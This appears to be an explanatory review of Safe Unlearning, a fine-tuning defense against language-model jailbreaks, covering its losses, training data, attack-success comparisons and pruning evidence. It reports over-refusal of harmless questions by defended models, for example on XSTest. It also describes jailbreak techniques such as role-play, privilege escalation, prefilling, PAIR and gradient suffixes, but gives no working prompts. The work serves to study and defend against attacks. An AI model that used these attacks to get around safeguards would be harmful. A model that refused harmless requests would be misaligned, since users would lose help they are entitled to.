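# Safe Unlearning: training a language model away from harmful answers as a defense against jailbreaks

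## The idea and the training method

Safe Unlearning is a method of fine-tuning a language model so that it becomes very unlikely to write harmful answers. It is a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a safety-trained model answer a harmful question it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to recognize and decline harmful requests, while Safe Unlearning mainly lowers the probability that the model generates harmful text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that models trained on at most 100 harmful questions, with no jailbreak prompts among them, resisted most jailbreaks, even those built around harmful questions absent from the training set.

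The authors work in the CoAI group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their paper has two quite different versions. The first, posted on 3 July 2024 and revised that November, was titled *Safe Unlearning*. The second, dated 20 May 2025, has the present title, newer models and a different main claim.

### Jailbreaks and refusal training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes these probabilities. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on harmful questions paired with refusals, which makes a refusal the most likely reply to such a question. In the paper, this baseline is called SFT, for supervised fine-tuning.

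Refusal training is vulnerable to changes in the prompt because it changes how the model responds only to the questions it saw in training and to prompts it treats as similar. A jailbreak keeps the harmful question but changes nearly everything around it. Role-play attacks ask the model to speak as a character without scruples. Privilege-escalation attacks tell it that it is running in an unrestricted mode. Attention-shifting attacks place the question inside a harmless-looking task or dictate the form of the reply, and reformatting attacks split the question into pieces for the model to put back together. Other attacks are generated automatically. In one type, a program generates variations on handwritten prompts. Gradient attacks append a string found by an optimization procedure that uses the model's internals.

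Zhang and colleagues started from the observation that jailbreak prompts with little in common draw out similar answers. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb gets roughly the same steps from a role-play prompt as from a reformatted one, because the steps depend on the bomb. Training on answers therefore gives a defender a much narrower target than training on prompts, which requires anticipating an open-ended variety of them.

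A model assigns a probability to an answer only in the context of a given prompt, so training that makes bomb instructions improbable after a plain question may not make them improbable after the same question inside a role-play. Only experiments can show whether the effect carries over. It does, and the authors attribute this to how the model represents harmful answers internally.

Perplexity is one of two measures that recur in the literature on this method, and it shows how improbable a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the negative mean log probability of the text's tokens, so a perplexity of 2 means that the token probabilities have a geometric mean of one half. In the 2025 version, harmful answers had a perplexity of 2.00 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, before any defense, 2.01 after refusal training, and about 2.6 × 10^14 after Safe Unlearning. Refusal training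 therefore left the average probability per token of the harmful text almost unchanged.

The other measurement is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts whose answers a classifier labels unsafe. In the 2024 version, the classifier was ShieldLM, a language model the same group had trained to detect unsafe answers, with some added rules. Under one of these rules, an answer that neither refuses nor contains anything unsafe counts as safe. A model that can no longer write sentences therefore scores well, so a low attack success rate means little unless someone also checks that the model still works.

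### Earlier unlearning methods

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it lacked certain knowledge. *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with only Forget Data* (2024) gives the usual, stricter definition, which is fine-tuning a model until it resembles one trained without a given "forget" set. That definition suits private records or copyrighted books, where one can at least imagine retraining from scratch without them. It suits harmful answers less well. The harmful answers in Safe Unlearning come from a different model, so the target model may never have trained on them, in which case leaving them out would change nothing. Safe Unlearning aims to stop the model from producing a type of content. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) treats this task, capability control, as separate from data removal, and warns that a model may rebuild an unlearned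 capability from the harmless knowledge it keeps.

In October 2023, Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu introduced unlearning as a way to align language models in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. To remove harmful answers, one of their targets, they used gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with the sign of each update reversed. They also trained on normal text to preserve the model's other behavior. Part of the method's appeal was its low cost, since it needs examples of bad answers but no carefully written good ones.

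In April 2024, Weikai Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to jailbreaks with a method called Eraser. It was meant to unlearn harmful knowledge while retaining general knowledge and the model's existing safety alignment. Safe Unlearning has nearly the same goals, so its overall plan was not new when it appeared in July 2024.

The loss function, which training tries to minimize, is the part of Safe Unlearning borrowed most directly from other work. It comes from Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Salesforce published in the same month as Eraser. They started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way of training on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and kept only the half of the formula that concerns the worse answer. They wanted to make a model unlearn without the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.

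### The training data

The forget set consists of harmful questions, each with harmful answers and a refusal. For the 2024 version, the researchers took 100 questions from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. A safety-trained model does not readily supply harmful answers, so they used Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a variant of Meta's Llama 3 that answers without the usual refusals. They sampled 20 answers to each question and kept the 5 that differed most from one another. ChatGPT wrote one refusal per question and was told to give reasons if it declined.

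The retain set holds harmless questions with helpful answers. The authors used 500 questions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with answers by GPT-4. According to the *Safe Unlearning* code repository, the training set has five harmless questions for every harmful one, a ratio the authors kept when they shrank the set to 20 harmful questions. The full set has 500 harmful answers, 100 refusals and 500 helpful answers, which is small enough that training a seven-billion-parameter model took about two hours on four data-center GPUs.

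Using several answers per question helps most when there are few questions. Adding more answers to each of 20 harmful questions improved the defense of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model built on Meta's Llama 2, but the gain was small with 100 questions. For the 2025 version, the authors switched to questions from HarmBench, a later and more varied collection, and to UltraChat, another public dialogue dataset.

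### The losses

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a harmful answer, and Pref is the probability that the reference model assigns to the same answer. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so P and Pref start out equal.

Gradient ascent uses log P itself as the loss and minimizes it. Because log P has no lower bound, the loss has no minimum at which training would stop. In ordinary training, the gradient on the score of a token with probability p is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks as the token becomes certain. Gradient ascent reverses the sign but keeps the same factor, so the gradient grows toward its maximum size as p falls toward zero. Training therefore keeps changing parameters that the model also uses for everything else, even after the answer has become very unlikely.

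Training curves for Vicuna-7B in the 2024 version show that gradient ascent quickly drove harmful answers to extremely low probabilities. The model then gave broken, repetitive replies to complicated jailbreak prompts. Adding a threshold did not fix this, because even with the threshold set at a log probability of −15, the value could still fall to nearly −60. A higher threshold risked leaving the harmful answers in place, and small changes to the weight of the loss had large effects.

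The unlearning loss of Safe Unlearning, adapted from NPO, is

L(unlearn) = −log σ(−β · log(P / Pref)) = log(1 + (P / Pref)^β)

averaged over the harmful answers, where σ is the logistic function and β a positive constant. This loss does have a floor. As P goes to zero, it goes to zero too, and there is ever less to gain from pushing further. Differentiating with respect to log P gives the strength of the push:

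W = β · P^β / (P^β + Pref^β)

For gradient ascent, the corresponding weight is always 1. With β = 1, W starts at 1/2, because P equals Pref. When P has fallen to a tenth of Pref, W is 0.1/1.1, or 0.091. At a hundredth, it is 0.01/1.01, or 0.0099, about a fiftieth of its starting value. Most of the training therefore goes to the harmful answers that are still probable, and almost none to those the model has largely dropped. β sets how sharply W falls as P falls. If β is very small, the exponents nearly remove the difference between P and Pref, so W stays near β/2 and the method becomes gradient ascent with a smaller step.

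How much a tenfold fall in P means depends on whether P is the probability of the entire answer or an average per token. For an entire answer of 300 tokens, a hundredfold fall needs each token to become only about 1.5% less probable, so the push would fade before the model had changed noticeably. The repository's documentation does not specify which quantity the loss uses, but the threshold of −15 suggests that it uses the average. A 300-token answer with a perplexity of 2 has a total log probability of about −208, which is already below −15 before training begins. If P is a per-token average, a fall to a hundredth of Pref raises the perplexity from 2 to 200, which is a real change in behavior.

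The perplexity is also far short of 10^14. At least in Qwen2.5-3B, the adaptive weight evidently slows the fall in the probability of harmful answers without fixing a level at which it settles. In the 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, the perplexity was lower but still about 2.8 × 10^8. A few extreme answers can account for much of an average perplexity this large. It is fair to say that training becomes gentler as it goes on. The authors argue that the weight keeps training stable, and their curves for Vicuna-7B support this.

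The remaining two losses are conventional. L(refuse) is the negative log probability of the refusal after a harmful question, and L(retain) is the negative log probability of the helpful answer after a harmless one. Making them small makes those answers likely. The total is a weighted sum:

L = a · L(unlearn) + b · L(refuse) + c · L(retain)

The weight on the unlearning loss needs some tuning. For Vicuna-7B, values of about 0.3 to 0.5 worked well. A weight of 0.1 left the attack success rate much higher, and 0.7 brought back some repetitive answers to jailbreaks. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model from the French company Mistral, the authors used 1.0.

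Safe Unlearning uses a separate loss to raise the probability of refusals directly, because DPO's training on pairs of better and worse answers doesn't ensure that it rises. DPO rewards a gap between the two answers, and it can widen that gap by lowering the probability of both, as long as the harmful answer's falls faster. In the training curves of the 2024 version, the probability of refusals did sometimes drop along with that of harmful answers. The model then had no good reply left and produced repetitive text.

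### What each loss contributes

Without the unlearning loss, the method is essentially refusal training. The paper's main evidence is a comparison of the two. After training on 20 harmful questions, the attack success rate against Vicuna-7B on unseen questions inside jailbreaks was 7.7% with Safe Unlearning and 66.6% with SFT.

Without the refusal loss, the model often answers harmful questions with repetitive gibberish. The 2024 version measured this by counting answers that contain a run of identical tokens. On the 100 harmful training questions, 71% of Vicuna-7B's answers and 95% of Mistral's contained the same token at least 50 times in a row. With the refusal loss, neither model repeated a token even three times in a row. Lowering the probability of harmful answers raises the probability of other text, and an unlearning loss alone doesn't specify which text. Under the ShieldLM rules,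 such gibberish would count as a successful defense.

The retain loss keeps the model useful for ordinary requests. In the 2025 version, removing it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a judge model marks out of ten, from 6.78 to 3.23. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3's score fell from 5.55 to 4.13. The 2024 version reported similar drops for older models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Vicuna-7B fell from 68% to 33% and Mistral from 90% to 4%.

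Without the retain loss, scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, hardly changed, falling from 67.4 to 66.3 for Llama-3.1 and from 58.9 to 58.4 for Mistral-v0.3. The models could still pick out the right answer about as often as before, but they no longer readily gave it in free text. The authors therefore attribute the damage in the 2024 version to over-refusal, the refusing of harmless questions. This is a warning about the method as a whole, because a model can stop stating information that it evidently still retains.

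### How the claim changed

The 2024 version presents Safe Unlearning as a new defense and emphasizes its efficiency. Training on 20 plain harmful questions lowered Vicuna-7B's attack success rate on unseen, jailbroken questions from 82.6% to 7.7%. The authors compared this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had received safety training on about 100,000 examples and still had a rate of 21.9% with a safety instruction added to its prompt. They released two trained models and their data in July 2024.

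By May 2025, Zhang and colleagues had shifted their emphasis from their own method to a broader claim about language models. They now describe the method as a light extension of NPO and credit the results to unlearning in general. Their main finding, which they call the ripple effect, is that unlearning some harmful answers also suppresses others that were never in the training set. In the title's example, a model that unlearns the steps for theft also unlearns the steps for making a bomb. The evidence grew to more than 100 experimental runs, covering other unlearning methods as well as their own, and the figure in the abstract became a fall from more than 70% to less than 10% with 100 training samples.

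*RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, also uses the term "ripple effect", but for the unwanted side effects of editing a model. For example, removing knowledge of virology can damage what the model knows about allergies. The process may well be the same in both cases. Whether the spread of forgetting is protective or damaging depends on what is closely related to the material being unlearned.

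The website of NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences, lists *From Theft to Bomb-Making* with a lightly edited abstract. The new version replaces a sentence on the potential limitations of unlearning with one on the "generalization boundary" of the ripple effect. The listing does not establish that the paper appeared in the main program, because the site also lists workshop papers, including *RippleBench*.

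In *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later proposed another unlearning method for safety. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) call unlearning a promising defense but say that current methods remain vulnerable to diverse jailbreaks.

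## Attack tests: how well the defense holds and against what it was compared

### The 2024 tests

For the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100 plain harmful questions, then attacked them with 20 jailbreak prompts not used in training. These were eight automatically generated prompts, four role-play attacks and eight others, which covered attention shifting, privilege escalation, reformatting and a gradient attack. The full test used several sets of harmful questions and contained 10,857 queries.

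Two of the question sets were new to the models. One has 100 questions from GPTFuzzer, a project on generating jailbreaks automatically. The other has 217 questions from WildAttack in nine categories, including malware, fraud and hate speech. Questions that could draw unsafe answers from ChatGPT without a jailbreak were first removed, along with controversial topics whose safety is hard to judge, so the test leans toward clear-cut cases.

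Without a defense, Vicuna-7B gave unsafe answers 82.6% of the time when the GPTFuzzer questions were placed inside jailbreak prompts. The rate was 68.6% after refusal training, 11.9% after DPO and 4.4% after Safe Unlearning. When Safe Unlearning used only 20 harmful questions for training, the rate was 7.7%.

The researchers also ran a gradient search against each trained model separately, because fixed prompts don't test how a defense holds up when an attacker adapts to it. The search optimizes for a reply that begins with agreement. On the GPTFuzzer questions, it succeeded against Vicuna 54% of the time after refusal training, 30% after DPO and 1% after Safe Unlearning. For Mistral-v0.2, the rates were 68%, 32% and 2%. The models trained with Safe Unlearning typically either refused outright or agreed at first and then refused in the next sentence.

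A wider test by the same group found a higher average attack success rate. *AISafetyLab* (2025) describes a toolkit for running many attacks and defenses under the same conditions. Its attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 14.8% of the time on average against Safe Unlearning, the lowest rate among the training-based defenses. One attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, still succeeded more than 40% of the time, although many of the answers were only fictional stories.

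### The 2025 comparison with other methods

HarmBench contains 200 standard harmful behaviors. The 2025 version used 100 of them, chosen at random, for training and the other 100 for testing. It applied the defense to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A classifier released with HarmBench, with a reported accuracy of about 94.5%, judged the answers.

This time several of the attacks adapted to the model. These were the gradient search, a genetic search that mutates and recombines readable prompts, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after seeing the target's reply. The tests also included ten handwritten templates and a prefilling attack, which supplies the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

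They compared Safe Unlearning with three other methods besides refusal training:

- DPO multiplies the gap it rewards, here between the probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer, by a constant β. With a small β, the gap has to grow much wider before the pressure fades. The authors tried a large and a small value.
- RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on hidden states, the vectors a model computes for each token inside its layers. At one chosen layer, it pushes the hidden states of harmful answers toward a random vector while holding those of harmless text near their original values.
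- Circuit Breakers also changes hidden states but has no random target. It trains the model until its hidden states for a harmful answer are at right angles to the ones the original model would compute. A second loss again keeps harmless text in place.

The table gives attack success rates on the unseen half of HarmBench and over-refusal rates on XSTest. All figures are percentages, with Mistral-v0.3 first and Llama-3.1 second.

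| Method | Handwritten templates | Genetic search | Gradient search | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74.2 / 67.8 | 94 / 91 | 87 / 73 | 73 / 80 | 2.8 / 4.0 |
| Refusal training (SFT) | 27.3 / 54.3 | 77 / 78 | 84 / 68 | 65 / 69 | 5.6 / 4.4 |
| DPO, large β | 7.7 / 24.1 | 19 / 42 | 28 / 34 | 41 / 48 | 17.6 / 8.8 |
| DPO, small β | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 25 / 14 | 24.4 / 35.6 |
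| RMU | 14.6 / 0.5 | 18 / 11 | 23 / 8 | 52 / 9 | 2.0 / 11.6 |
| Circuit Breakers | 7.4 / 3.9 | 8 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 19 / 7 | 10.0 / 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7 / 0.8 | 4 / 1 | 5 / 4 | 26 / 15 | 7.2 / 29.6 |

Refusal training did almost nothing against prefilling attacks, which still succeeded 85% of the time on Mistral and 88% on Llama-3.1. This would be expected if refusal training mainly changes how a model begins its reply. Safe Unlearning reduced both rates to zero.

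Safe Unlearning is clearly effective, but it is not the best method in the table. DPO with a small β matched or beat it on every attack, and Circuit Breakers had lower attack success rates under gradient search and PAIR on both models. The three methods use quite different losses, but all make harmful answers very improbable. The protection therefore seems to come more from that effect than from any particular training method.

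The two versions of DPO support this reading. On Mistral, unseen harmful answers had a perplexity of about 40 with the large β and about 17 million with the small one, and the small β gave far better protection. Perplexity does not reliably predict smaller differences in protection, though. Safe Unlearning left Mistral with a perplexity about 35 times as high as Circuit Breakers did, yet PAIR succeeded more often against Safe Unlearning.

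On Llama-3.1, DPO with a large β raised perplexity only from 1.71 to 2.2, while the success rate of the handwritten templates fell from 67.8% to 24.1%. Perplexity is averaged over the whole answer, so it can rise only slightly even when a few tokens become much less probable. In a 300-token answer, the same rise would occur if about eight tokens each became 10,000 times less probable and the rest did not change.

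PAIR is the most effective attack against Safe Unlearning, succeeding 26% of the time on Mistral and 15% on Llama-3.1. Many of the successful attacks involve open-ended requests. Circuit Breakers does better on Llama-3.1, where PAIR succeeds on 7 of 100 questions, compared with 15 for Safe Unlearning. But the 95% intervals from sampling error alone overlap, at roughly 3% to 14% for Circuit Breakers and 9% to 23% for Safe Unlearning, so the order of the best methods is uncertain. The gap between all of them and refusal training is much too large to be chance.

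The paper also reports two further attacks on a smaller set of methods. A program that varies handwritten prompts succeeded 1% of the time against Safe Unlearning on both models. An attack that disguises the question and gets the model to reconstruct it succeeded 7% of the time on Llama-3.1 and 14% on Mistral, down from 75% and 76%.

Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family. On the versions with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Safe Unlearning cut the success rate of handwritten templates from between 42% and 46% to 0.6% or less. The success rate of gradient search fell from 65% to 4% on the smallest model and from 53% to 1% on the largest, and that of prefilling fell to zero on all three. The paper does not report results for PAIR or over-refusal, the method's two weakest areas, on these models. Qwen2.5-32B appears to be the largest model with published results for Safe Unlearning,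 and there appear to be none for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

### Over-refusal and other costs

XSTest includes 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Safe Unlearning raised the share of these that Llama-3.1 refused from 4.0% (10 questions) to 29.6% (74 questions). Some of the low attack success on Llama-3.1 may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse questions that look suspicious, although Circuit Breakers gave the model similar protection with only 13 refusals.

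The increase in over-refusal varies between models. On Mistral, the rate rose only to 7.2%, less than with Circuit Breakers. DPO with a small β, the strongest defense in the comparison, had high over-refusal on both models. Zhang and colleagues note that adding such borderline questions to the harmless training data can substantially reduce over-refusal, as earlier work on Circuit Breakers had found.

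Other abilities barely changed. MMLU scores went from 67.8 to 67.4 on Llama-3.1 and from 59.7 to 58.9 on Mistral, and MT-Bench scores moved by less than 0.05 points. The 2024 version also includes a test with 100 harmless questions, written for the paper, on subjects related to the unlearned answers. For example, after training on explosives, the models were asked about the use of potassium nitrate in fertilizer. Vicuna gave detailed and useful answers to 98% of the questions and Mistral-v0.2 to 97%. The published examples are basic questions, so this is a limited test of what the models lost.

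### Problems with the baselines and the data split

The undefended models in the 2025 version are versions of Meta's and Mistral's released models that the authors fine-tuned on the harmless part of the training data, so that they would differ from the defended models only in the safety training. This is a sensible control, but the authors acknowledge that fine-tuning on harmless data can itself weaken a model's safety.

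Fine-tuning can make a model much easier to jailbreak. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with the 20 jailbreak prompts and the ShieldLM judge from the earlier tests. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on medical instructions raised attack success on jailbroken GPTFuzzer questions from 18.1% to 60.3%. The rate rose from 29.2% to 45.9% for OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but a one-billion-parameter Llama became slightly safer. Some of the headline fall from more than 70% to less than 10% may therefore come from repairing damage that the fine-tuning had done. How much is unclear without figures for the released Llama-3.1 and Mistral models.

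The title's example of theft and bomb-making implies that the defense transfers from one kind of harm to another. The random split does not test this directly, because each half of HarmBench's 200 behaviors will contain most of the same kinds of harm, even though the individual behaviors are meant to be distinct. A direct test would train on some categories and attack the model with others.

Safe Unlearning worked about as well on unseen questions as on trained ones. On Llama-3.1, gradient search succeeded 4% of the time on both sets, and PAIR succeeded 14% of the time on trained questions and 15% on unseen ones. The defense may generalize broadly, or the two halves of the question set could be so similar that the unseen questions were hardly new. On Mistral, however, PAIR's success rate was higher on unseen questions (26%) than on trained ones (17%).

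The 2024 version is somewhat stronger on this point because its training and test questions came from different collections. It compares the questions' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The average cosine similarity was 0.43 among 20 training questions, against 0.26 between those questions and GPTFuzzer and 0.28 between them and WildAttack. In a manual check, only 6.0% of the GPTFuzzer questions and 7.8% of the WildAttack questions had a similar training question. But theft appears in both the training data and the GPTFuzzer set, so this version does not isolate transfer between categories either.

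The refusal baseline is also weaker than it could be, because it was trained on plain questions without any jailbreaks. Safe Unlearning was trained without jailbreaks too, so the comparison is even, and it shows that unlearning protects a model far more than refusal training on the same questions. But a developer can also generate jailbreaks and train a model to refuse them, and neither version compares Safe Unlearning with that method.

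Neither version tests an attack spread over several turns of conversation. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) gives some reason to run one. Gradient attacks were usually the strongest in its experiments, but not always. After Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, had unlearned biology knowledge with a method called ELM, a multi-turn attack raised its accuracy on biology questions from 26.63% to 54.05%, while gradient search raised it to 49.25%.

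### Tests by other groups

Most outside results come from researchers proposing rival methods, who have less reason to tune Safe Unlearning carefully. *SafeLLM* (2025) reports the results most favorable to Safe Unlearning, with attack success rates of about 7% or less on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-J, an older open model. The figures for Vicuna and Llama-2 are nearly identical, which is odd because the two models had such different safety training.

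Shi and colleagues compared Safe Unlearning with their own method, Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU), which they presented at ACL 2025. CKU scores neurons by their importance for useful knowledge, freezes the most important ones and applies gradient ascent to the rest. The comparison used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with AdvBench questions for training. On Llama-3, the attack success rate against Safe Unlearning ranged from 0.58% to 10.79% across three types of jailbreak. The rate against CKU was lower for all three, by at most 1.2 percentage points.

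The baselines include RSFT, a form of refusal training that uses attack prompts, refined over several rounds. Safe Unlearning's large advantage disappears against RSFT. On Llama-3, a simplified gradient attack with three ready-made strings succeeded on 1.92% of AdvBench questions after RSFT and 3.27% after Safe Unlearning. On AdvExtent, a set of new questions on similar topics, genetic search succeeded on 13.91% after RSFT and 10.79% after Safe Unlearning. Safe Unlearning also kept a higher MT-Bench score, 8.08 against 7.44 for RSFT.

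An attack that only changes the sampling settings, such as how randomly the model picks tokens, had very different results. Without a safety prompt, it succeeded 73% of the time against Safe Unlearning on Llama-2 and 70% on Llama-3. The rates against CKU were only slightly lower, at 71% and 69%. Adding a safety prompt lowered all four rates to 8% or less. Shi and colleagues counted any answer without a recognized refusal phrase as a success, so harmless or meaningless replies may have inflated the rates. The attack also tries about twenty settings, which may give each question many chances to draw a harmful answer.

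Wang and colleagues, who presented Jailbreak Path Unlearning (JPU) at ACL 2026, ran a harder test. JPU trains on jailbreaks that work against the current model and updates the connections that seem to carry them. Most of their figures for Safe Unlearning's attack success are identical to those in CKU's comparison, so they do not count as a second test. The new results come from a mixed set of about 70,000 prompts, made by applying six attack methods to 50 AdvBench questions. The table gives percentages, with Llama-2-7B-Chat first and Llama-3-8B-Instruct second.

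| Method | Success on the mixed attack set | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 21.15 / 16.43 | 28.80 / 3.20 |
| RSFT | 15.20 / 15.10 | 36.42 / 6.00 |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.45 / 15.65 | 27.78 / 5.44 |
| Circuit Breakers | 11.15 / 14.80 | 29.78 / 5.56 |
| CKU | 8.15 / 14.10 | 25.56 / 5.11 |
| JPU | 4.44 / 12.20 | 22.40 / 1.60 |

On Llama-3, Safe Unlearning made almost no difference, and refusal training on attack prompts did slightly better. On Llama-2, Safe Unlearning cut successful attacks by about a third and did better than RSFT. Both effects are much smaller than the 2025 version's drop in attack success on Llama-3.1, from 67.8% to 0.8%.

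JPU's own results make it look better than it is, because its training used the same 50 questions and mostly the same attack families as the test. This overlap doesn't explain why Safe Unlearning did poorly against RSFT and the other baselines. The scoring, which again relied on refusal phrases, might explain part of that. All six rates on Llama-3 lie between 12% and 17%, a narrow range that would make sense if many of the counted successes were replies that were neither refusals nor harmful. The mix of attacks is also uneven, as three of the six attack methods supplied about 97% of the prompts and suffixes. The low starting rates matter too, because a defense has less room to improve a model that already resists most attacks.

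The over-refusal results are more favorable to Safe Unlearning. Over-refusal rises by about two points on Llama-3, compared with more than 25 on Llama-3.1 in the 2025 version. Different training data may explain the gap. The measurements may also differ, because neither 27.78% nor 5.44% corresponds to a whole number of XSTest's 250 harmless questions, while the figures for the undefended models and JPU do.

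Sasaki and colleagues did not test Safe Unlearning, but their results limit what one can conclude about unlearning in general. They applied gradient ascent to 40,000 harmful examples while preserving medical ability in four small models. Afterward, plain harmful questions never succeeded, but the same kinds of question inside jailbreaks succeeded between 21% and 42% of the time. DPO did better than gradient ascent on all four models. Training a model not to give harmful answers to plain questions can evidently leave it vulnerable to jailbreaks, and how well the protection extends to jailbreaks depends on the method and the model.

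## Evidence from inside the model: why the protection spreads

Different jailbreaks of the same question draw out similar answers, which could explain why unlearning one answer protects against many jailbreaks of that question. This does not explain why unlearning answers about theft would also suppress answers about bombs. To explain that, Zhang and colleagues propose that harmful answers resemble one another whatever their subject, both in their wording and in how the model represents them.

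### Plots of hidden states

The 2024 version of *Safe Unlearning* plots hidden states from the last layer of Vicuna-7B, taken at the final token of each question or answer. Plain harmful questions form a group, and wrapping the same questions in jailbreak prompts moves them into new groups. This fits the results of refusal training, which almost eliminated unsafe answers to plain questions but left most jailbreaks working on Vicuna.

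Harmful answers also form a group, separate from harmless ones, although they vary widely in length and subject. The researchers gave the model each answer with an empty question, so the wording of the questions cannot explain the grouping. The 2025 version has similar plots for Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v0.3. The researchers infer that making a few answers in the group less likely also makes the others less likely.

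The plots use t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbors in the original space stay close. If the original data contain well-separated, roughly round clusters, t-SNE will show them. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same plot as data with strongly separated ones.

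The proof depends on how t-SNE measures similarity. It converts the squared distance d² between two points into exp(−d²/2s²), where s sets the size of the neighborhood, and divides the result by the sum of the same quantity over all other points. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the plot stays the same. But if the constant is large enough, all the points are almost equally far apart and the clusters in the data nearly disappear. Bergam and colleagues also showed that t-SNE cannot depict extreme outliers, and that adding a single point can destroy the clusters in a plot.

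The plots therefore cannot show how strongly a model separates harmful answers from harmless ones. They suggest that the hidden states differ consistently, because t-SNE does not use the labels and would be unlikely to separate the two groups by chance. But the harmless answers in the plots respond to harmless questions, so the groups differ in subject as well as in harmfulness. Harmless answers about dangerous subjects would make a better comparison.

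### Token probabilities

Token probabilities show more directly what the model has unlearned. In an example from the 2025 version, the probability of "Here" as the opening of a list fell from 0.230 to 1.66 × 10^−11 in a harmful answer, but only from 0.934 to 0.928 in a harmless one. Training suppressed the word only in the harmful answer, which helps explain why the model still handles ordinary requests.

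Harmful answers on different subjects also share practical steps, such as using a fake ID. The 2024 version illustrates this with an answer to a question that was not in the training set, how to sneak into a movie theater. Before unlearning, Vicuna gave more than 99% of the answer's tokens a probability above 0.001. Afterward, it gave almost all the specific steps a low probability, including using a fake ID, which also appeared in training answers, and posing as a film critic with a fake camera, which did not. A manual check of 100 answers to unseen questions showed the same pattern in both Vicuna and Mistral.

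The fake camera example shows that unlearning also suppresses expressions with no counterpart in the training answers, but the effect seems stronger for expressions that the training answers share. In the examples from the 2024 version, the probability of tokens in shared expressions fell to around 10^−11 in answers to unseen questions. The probability of a word from an expression with no counterpart fell from 0.998 to 0.00004, which is still about a million times higher than for the tokens in shared expressions. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so the size of the difference may not be typical.

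The model must have become less likely to continue a harmful answer, as well as less likely to start one, because prefilling attacks, which supply the opening, also failed.

### Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers

Plots and probabilities don't show whether harmful answers on different subjects depend on the same parts of the model. In April 2026, Orgad, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. They used pruning, which means setting selected weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero.

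The researchers first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful AdvBench requests. They then gave every weight W a score

I = W · ∂L/∂W

averaged over 412 examples, where L is the negative log probability of the harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes L by approximately −I. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight whose removal would make harmful answers less probable. The researchers scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and spared those that mattered most for them. They pruned the remaining weights with the most negative harmful scores.

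The pruned weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of 8 billion. Removing them sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak, with little loss on general benchmarks. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

Another control tested whether the method could isolate abilities other than harmful generation. The researchers tried to remove factual recall, using trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They could not do so cleanly, because harmful generation declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. Harmful generation therefore seems unusually separable from the model's other abilities.

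Orgad and colleagues also tested whether the effect of pruning transfers between categories of harm, which the random split of HarmBench could not show. They chose weights to prune using examples from one category, excluding any that also belonged to a second, and tested the pruned model only on the second. Pruning weights chosen from malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The effect transferred substantially from every category they tried to the others. The sets of weights chosen from different harms overlapped consistently, but their overlap with weights chosen from TriviaQA was close to zero.

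This is good evidence that different harms share a mechanism, which makes the ripple effect much less surprising. It shows that the pruned weights are necessary for much of the harmful output, but not that they are sufficient. The set of pruned weights is also incomplete in at least one model. One attack fills the prompt with 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. After pruning, it kept 56% of its original harmfulness score on Llama-3.1 and less than 8% on two larger Qwen models.

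### How the separation develops in training

Harmful generation becomes easier to separate as a model goes through safety training. The table shows how much pruning reduced harmfulness scores while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The researchers tested each model with prefilling, first with its ability to refuse intact and then with refusals disabled. The OLMo rows show successive training stages of one model.

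| Model | Reduction with refusals intact | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B after DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
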